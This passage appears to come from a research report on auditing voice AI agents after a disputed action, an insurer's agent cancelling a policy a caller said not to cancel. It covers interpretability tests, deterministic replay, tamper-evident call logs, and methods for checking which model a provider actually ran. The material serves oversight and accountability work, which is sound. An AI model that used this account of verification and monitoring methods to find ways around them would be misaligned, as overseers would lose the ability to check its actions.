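Billa asked whether end-to-end models make something like a transcript internally and then rely on it. In the first test, Billa used the logit lens to decode text from the last layer examined in Ultravox and gave it to a second copy of the same language model. The decoded text was poor, and only about 34% of its tokens appeared in the correct transcript. The table compares the second copy's answers with Ultravox's own:

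| Task | Agreement with Ultravox (kappa) | Accuracy from decoded text | Ultravox's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.94 | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Commonsense questions | 0.25 | 33.1% | 66.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.14 | 51.3% | 84.2% |
| Emotion in television dialogue | 0.15 | 22.4% | 42.1% |

A few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a news topic, so even fragmentary text gives the right answer. Sentiment can depend on one "not", and the second copy did little better than guessing when it used the decoded text. Ultravox itself was right 84.2% of the time, so its states must usually have contained the information it needed in a form the logit lens didn't recover. If an investigator decoded the cancelled-policy call this way and found no "don't", the method might have missed it. The high agreement on news topics also doesn't prove that Ultravox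 used the decoded words, because a cascade with a separate recogniser agreed with Ultravox almost as closely.

The second test was an intervention. Billa used a method called LEACE, which finds and removes the directions that linearly predict a chosen property. The main version removed 159 directions that predicted the first word of each recording, at nine layers at once. Others targeted the order of the letters, how often each letter occurred, or the pitch and loudness of the voice. As a control, Billa also removed 159 random directions. These are the accuracies for Ultravox:

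| What Billa removed | Number of directions | News topics | Sentiment | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 82.9% | 86.1% | 40.8% |
| First word | 159 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Order of letters | 49 | 9.0% | 63.8% | 3.1% |
| Letter counts | 48 | 5.9% | 19.4% | 3.1% |
| Pitch and loudness | 2 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.7% |
| Random directions | 159 | 78.9% | 84.6% | 18.9% |

Billa concludes that the models need their internal text to do these tasks. Qwen2-Audio also fell to 0.0% on every task after the main erasure but still scored 74.0% on news topics after the random erasure.

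Losing the caller's words probably doesn't explain the zeros on its own. The sentiment task has two possible answers, so a model that could still reply without those words should be right about half the time. To get all 1,000 examples wrong with valid answers, it would have to identify the right answer and give the other one. It seems much more likely that the model stopped giving valid answers, though this is an inference from the scores. If so, the erasure may have damaged the model's general ability to write, and the result doesn't measure how much the model depended on the words in the audio.

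Two details of the method make this more plausible. Billa applied the erasure both while the model processed the recording and while it wrote its answer, and writing "positive" or "negative" presumably requires some of the same directions. Billa also switched off a correction that normally preserves the average state, because the average came from audio and made the model collapse when it generated text. Without the correction, the erasure may have pushed the states far outside their usual range.

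The random control doesn't rule this out. It removes the same number of directions, but 159 random directions out of about 4,096 contain on average only about 4% of a state's squared length, and directions that predict words may contain much more. The number of directions removed is a poor measure of damage, since removing just two, for pitch and loudness, lowered Ultravox's sentiment score by 15.7 points, compared with 1.5 points for the 159 random ones.

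A better test would erase the directions only at the audio positions, count invalid answers separately, and use a control that changes the states by the same amount. The 63.8% sentiment score after removing letter order is more informative than the zeros, because the model still did better than guessing. This result suggests that Ultravox used some of the letter-order information to judge sentiment but could also rely on other information.

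The emotion scores need similarly careful interpretation. Removing pitch and loudness lowered Qwen2-Audio's score by 18 points, but removing random directions lowered it by 24, so the task was sensitive to almost any disturbance. Billa gives the same warning.

### Unintended effects and missing access

LEACE removes only what a linear classifier could use, so a model may keep the same information in a nonlinear form. An insurer that used LEACE to erase "don't" and saw no change in the agent's behaviour couldn't be sure that it had removed the word.

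An erasure can also remove too much. When Billa removed pitch and loudness from Qwen2-Audio's states, the score of a probe that reads text from them fell by up to 0.25, from about 0.5. Sound and text shared some directions in those states. If a lender erased accent from such a model and the recommendation changed, the erasure might also have altered how the model interpreted the applicant's words.

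Patches and strong pushes can create combinations of states that never occur in normal use. *Inherited Heads* (2026), for example, steered three audio models towards one segment of a recording. At the strength where the intervention reached its full effect, about four fifths of the extra attention came from the written prompt and from positions that attract attention regardless of content. The rest came from the other segments, the intended source. An investigator who checked only the output could have missed this.

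Testing one part of a network at a time can also miss a cause that is spread over many parts. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes this problem for facts in text models. If several parts of an agent's network carried the "don't", patching each one separately might never change the action, even though patching them together would.

All of these methods need the model's weights, so for a closed service only the vendor, which has an interest in the result, could use them. Most of the published tests asked for a single word or label, and none involved a tool call. Peng and Nuchged note that nobody knows whether their findings extend to models that generate speech, or to those that send different inputs through different parts of the network.

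### From a mechanism to one call

A successful intervention supports a claim about how a model works on the inputs the investigator tested. Suppose the insurer patches the agent's hidden states on 200 recordings of customers who said "don't", and the agent's action changes in 180 of them. The insurer can say that the patched states usually carry the negation into the agent's decision. The cancelled-policy call could still be one of the exceptions, especially since the agent made a mistake in it.

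To draw a conclusion about that call, the insurer has to run the intervention on the call's own audio, with the same model version, instructions and earlier conversation. It should choose the layer and the size of the change beforehand on other recordings, then repeat the test many times with a control. Suppose the agent cancels the policy in 48 of 50 unaltered runs. It keeps the policy in 46 of 50 runs when the insurer strengthens the "don't" at layer 20, but in only 3 of 50 when the insurer makes an unrelated change of the same size. If the agent also still cancels for callers who ask it to, the insurer would have good evidence that a stronger "don't" at that layer would have changed the outcome.

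The caller couldn't tell from that evidence alone why the agent cancelled. The "don't" may have had little effect because the model misheard it, or because something else in the conversation outweighed it. If a well-tested probe had found the word in the unaltered states, the insurer could reasonably describe the error as a bad decision. If the agent kept the policy in nearly all the unaltered runs, there would be no consistent error to correct by altering the states.

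## Replaying a call and checking that the log is genuine

An investigator can examine the model's hidden states from a past call only if the firm saved them or can recompute them by replaying the call, which means running the same model version on the stored inputs. Replay is usually more practical because the inputs take up far less space than the hidden states. But the second run may not match the first, and the provider may have retired the model. The caller or a court may also want proof that nobody altered the stored inputs and that the provider used the model it names.

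### What to store

For a model of Moshi's size, a five-minute call takes up about 1 GB as hidden states but about 14 MB as audio, at 24,000 samples a second and two bytes a sample. An insurer that handled a million such calls a year would need about a petabyte to store the states, or 14 terabytes to store the audio. If it ran the model itself, it could still save the states from the ten seconds before each cancellation, which would take up about 33 MB per cancellation.

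The audio alone isn't enough for a replay:

| What to store | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The caller's audio as the model received it | Resampling or noise reduction may have altered or removed a word |
| The start and end of each turn, and any interruptions | A different cut could include or drop the "don't" |
| The exact model version | Another version may act differently on the same audio |
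| The instructions, including any the provider added | They may tell the agent how to treat cancellations |
| The tool definitions and the results the tools returned | Both can influence what the agent does next |
| Earlier turns, the agent's replies and a note of anything the service dropped | The same sentence can mean something different in another conversation |
| The sampling settings and random seed | They determine how chance affected the output |

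Some of these are easy to miss. If a firm gives no instructions, OpenAI supplies default ones, which appear only in the session's opening event. A firm can also use a saved prompt template without fixing its version, or load tools from a remote server, and either may have changed before the replay. OpenAI's documented session settings include no seed and no temperature (which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens), so a customer can't reproduce the sampling.

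If the caller's audio that the insurer retrieved has already been through noise reduction, the insurer should switch noise reduction off for the replay, or the service will filter the audio twice. It should also switch off automatic turn detection and trigger each reply itself, so that the turns start and end where they did in the call. The agent's tools should connect to a test system that returns the original results, because the replay might otherwise cancel a real policy.

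### Why the same inputs can give different outputs

Even at a temperature of zero, when a model always picks the most probable token instead of choosing partly at random, its output can vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result:

$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0 \qquad\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1$$

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes most of the variation to how busy the server is. A server processes many customers' requests in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The agent's answer to one caller can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of processors can also change the output, even when the model always picks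 the most probable token.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen text model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Rounding errors are tiny, so they should change a choice only when two tokens are almost equally probable. If the insurer's agent gave cancelling a much higher probability than the alternatives, the cancellation should recur in nearly every temperature-zero replay, but if the probabilities were close, it might not.

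The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which made all 1,000 answers identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with a faster version of one component. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a later implementation in SGLang, a program for running language models.

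A firm would have to use this method during live calls as well as in the replay, because a replay can't match a run whose batch size nobody recorded. The firm would also have to keep the same hardware and software. With a closed service, only the provider could do this. A slowdown of around 60% could be hard to accept on a phone line.

### Keeping the original output fixed

With an open model, an investigator can feed in the stored inputs together with the output the model produced during the call, up to the tool call, instead of having the agent answer again. The model then recomputes its hidden states for the conversation that took place, so a single different token can't make the replay diverge from the original call.

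Recomputed states are close to the originals but not identical. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a text model, Llama 3.1 8B, at a late point in each of 2,000 answers. Among the 128 largest numbers in the last hidden state, 99.5% had the same exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its rough size. Across all 4,096 numbers, the share was 91.5%, because rounding affects small values most. A probe for "don't" would probably give much the same result on replayed states, but the insurer should repeat the replay to check.

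This kind of replay also shows how probable the cancellation was. If the model gave it a probability of 97%, the investigator should look for a mishearing or a bad decision. If the probability was 2%, the agent would nearly always have kept the policy, and random sampling picked the unlikely action. The insurer could then reduce the risk by lowering the temperature for tool calls.

To replay a call handled by a model that generates speech, the investigator needs the original text and sound tokens. A recording of the agent's voice isn't enough, because converting it back into tokens may give different ones. A closed service that returns only audio and a transcript doesn't give its customers these tokens.

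### When the provider retires the model

OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-realtime-2025-08-28 on 20 January 2027, less than 17 months after the date in its name. An investment firm that used the model would have to keep its call recordings for years after it could no longer replay them on that model.

A newer model is a poor substitute for the model that handled the call. If gpt-realtime-2.1 keeps the policy when it receives the caller's audio, the older model may still have misheard her. If the newer model also cancels the policy, her sentence may be hard to make out, but the two models could have failed for different reasons.

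Before the shutdown, the insurer should replay every disputed call and save the results. It can't do this for complaints that arrive later, so it should ask the provider to agree to keep retired models and replay calls on request. Storage needn't be expensive, because one copy of the weights serves every call. A model with eight billion parameters takes about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. The provider would also need to keep the surrounding software, such as the noise filter and the turn detector. A firm that uses an open model can keep all of this itself.

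### Sealing the record

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, 32 bytes long with the widely used SHA-256 algorithm. Changing a single audio sample produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. If the insurer hashes the recording right after the call, it can later show that the file hasn't changed since.

Hashes of short entries need extra protection. Someone could guess that an entry reads "customer requested cancellation", hash that phrase and compare the results. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, give the usual solution, a commitment, which adds a random value $r$ to the message $m$ before hashing:

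$$c=\mathrm{Hash}(m\,\Vert\,r)$$

The insurer can publish $c$ without revealing the entry, then disclose $m$ and $r$ if a court asks for proof. If data protection law later requires it to delete the call, it can delete $r$ as well. Without $r$, nobody can use the remaining hash to check a guess at the contents.

A hash that only the insurer holds proves little, because the insurer could edit the file and compute a new hash. A trusted timestamp, in which an outside service signs the hash together with the time, solves this without sending the call to the service. The insurer can also keep an append-only log in which each entry contains the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. The insurer should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the firm, since it could otherwise rebuild the whole log.

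To prove that one call belongs to a large sealed collection, the insurer can use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. For a million calls, the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and doesn't reveal the contents of any other call.

The same idea can be used to verify part of a recording. In *WaveCommitments*, Baser, Kale and colleagues (2026) developed a way to seal spectrograms (pictures of sound) and the numbers that speech encoders such as Whisper compute from audio. The owner can later prove that a short passage is authentic while keeping the rest private. In their tests, each proof took 128 to 157 bytes, compared with 4,280 to 6,480 for a Merkle tree. They designed the method for trading speech data in bulk, where smaller proofs matter. For one disputed sentence, an insurer could use the simpler Merkle tree, because a few extra kilobytes would make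 almost no difference.

Sealing can't detect a call that the insurer never logged. Consecutive call numbers and the phone company's records can help reveal missing calls. Sealing also can't correct a transcript that lacked the "don't" from the start. The insurer should therefore seal the audio and the events along with the transcript, so that a court can compare them.

### Checking which model answered

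The model version recorded in a log usually comes from the provider, and it may be wrong. The provider could save money by using a smaller model or by quantizing the advertised one (storing its numbers less precisely). It could also make a mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that hosted the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they used tools. It also cites a fault in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and made the model produce Thai or Chinese characters in reply to English prompts.

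TOPLOC checks a model through its hidden states. The provider saves a compressed record of the 128 largest numbers in the last layer every 32 tokens. A verifier who has the weights recomputes the states and compares them. In Ong and colleagues' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, numerical precision or instructions, even when the added instruction was very short, and raised no false alarms. They warn that smaller changes to instructions would be harder to detect. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC to check work done on computers that strangers supplied for training a reasoning model.

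Karvonen and colleagues point out a gap in this approach. A provider could write an answer by other means, run the advertised model over the finished text and save a perfectly valid record. Their main method, Token-DiFR, closes the gap by checking the choice of tokens. Many systems pick a token by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total:

$$t=\arg\max_i\,(\ell_i+T g_i)$$

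Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is a random number that the seed determines. Suppose the scores for "cancel" and "keep" are 2.0 and 1.5, the temperature is 1, and the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the model should pick "keep". If the provider's output has "cancel" instead, the verifier has a gap of 0.3 to explain. Rounding can occasionally cause a small gap, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens. With the same seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

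Token-DiFR could almost perfectly identify a model quantized to four bits from 300 tokens of output. Detecting subtler changes took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. An agent that speaks for half of a five-minute call produces perhaps 500 text tokens, so one call would often be too short to reveal a subtle change. Activation-DiFR instead compares compressed hidden states. It needed only two tokens to detect the four-bit model, but it doesn't check how the provider sampled the tokens.

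Guo and colleagues propose random audits of closed services. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and then requires the provider to prove how it computed the answers, without disclosing the model. The method assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. Suppose each check of a bad answer has only a 1% chance of exposing it. To have a 95% chance of catching the provider, the auditor then needs

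$$N=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.1\times0.01)}\approx 3{,}000$$

requests. This could deter routine cheating, but it would reveal nothing about a provider that used the wrong model on the cancelled-policy call alone.

Attested hardware can produce evidence about a single call. It runs the model in a protected part of the processor and signs a statement that identifies the software. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the protected environment also hashes the inputs and outputs of each computation and signs the result. An insurer could use this to show that a particular model received the caller's audio and sent the cancellation. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds for a full attestation, which a voice service could do before the call begins. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the evidence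 is only as strong as the hardware, the list of approved software and the manufacturer's system for checking signatures.

Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights and then proves that those weights produced the output. *Sable* (2026) also includes the rule for when the model should stop, because a server could otherwise cut an answer short and still prove that the part it returned was genuine. These proofs are still far too slow for phone calls. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports 95 to 99 seconds for very short runs of TinyLlama, a model with only 1.1 billion parameters, although one proof can cover many requests.

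| Method | Source for the cost | Reported cost | Main limit in a dispute over one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Ong and colleagues | 258 bytes per 32 tokens and 0.26 milliseconds per token | Doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens |
| Token-DiFR | Karvonen and colleagues | Nothing extra for the provider | Needs the weights and seed, and often more than one call |
| Random audits | Guo and colleagues | About 1% lower throughput | Can miss a single bad call |
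| Attested hardware | Guo and colleagues | About 20% on Nvidia's H100 processors | Requires trust in the chip maker |
| Cryptographic proof (zkLLM) | Ong and colleagues | 986 seconds to prove one token from a 13-billion-parameter model | Too slow |

The tests of TOPLOC and DiFR used text models, and nobody appears to have published a test of any of these methods on an end-to-end speech model in conversation. *WaveCommitments* is the closest work on speech, but it verifies stored audio rather than a model's answers. *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) describes a 2020 system that recognised spoken keywords inside protected hardware on phones, though its purpose was privacy.

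At Moshi's rate of 12.5 positions a second, TOPLOC's records for a five-minute call would take about 30 KB, so size shouldn't be an obstacle. The extra parts in a speech service are a harder problem, because the verifier would have to cover the audio encoder, the sound tokens and, in models such as Qwen's, the separate network that produces the voice. A successful check would show only that the right model ran correctly, and that model could still have misheard the caller.

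### What an auditor can obtain

| Access | What the auditor can get | What the auditor still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of a closed service | The firm's recordings and events, and new runs until the version shuts down | Hidden states, the seed and independent proof of the model version |
| Open weights | Hidden states, interventions and replays with the original output fixed, with no shutdown date | Proof of what ran during the call, if another company hosted the model and kept no evidence |
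| Cooperation from the provider | Potentially all of this for a closed model, including retired versions | Independence, unless the auditor controls or observes the tests |

Most disputes will start with a customer of a closed service, and many verification methods need access that such customers don't have (*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, 2026). In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that tests on inputs and outputs alone can miss failures, give misleading results and offer little help in finding the causes of failures. The last point applies most directly here, because such tests can't always distinguish a mishearing from a bad decision.

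Under AS 1105, the US standard on audit evidence, auditors judge evidence by its relevance and reliability, and they generally treat evidence they obtain themselves as more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. The standard was written for financial statements, so it applies here only by analogy. By these criteria, a sealed transcript from a separate recogniser may be a reliable record of what the recogniser wrote, but it has limited relevance to what the answering model heard. Hidden states from a replay that the provider ran alone would be highly relevant, but they may be less reliable because the provider has an interest in the result.

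Providers have good reasons to limit deeper access. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for it or following its safety rules. The hidden states contain information about the caller's voice, and an auditor who received whole calls could learn about people's health or money. These concerns justify restricting what leaves the provider's premises, but not refusing every test.

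The provider could instead run the auditor's tests on its own computers and return only the results. For the cancelled-policy call, these might be the probability of the cancellation, the score from a probe for "don't" and the results of an intervention and its control. The auditor should choose the tests before anyone sees the results. It should also include calls with known answers, chosen so that the provider can't tell them apart from the disputed call. Attested hardware could show that the provider ran the agreed code.

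*TensorCommitments* (2026) suggests another safeguard, in which the provider commits to the hidden states during the original run and an auditor later checks a few of them. This would prevent the provider from substituting more convenient states after a complaint. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) proposes something similar for the features that a sparse autoencoder finds.

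How much access to the model is reasonable depends on what is at stake. If the recording contains a clear "don't", the insurer can restore the policy without finding out why the agent cancelled it, and a full investigation would probably cost more than the policy is worth. Correcting one decision isn't enough for a lender whose model may have marked down thousands of applicants for their accents. If paired recordings suggest a problem but don't show its cause, a regulator would have a much stronger case for asking the provider to allow supervised tests of the model.
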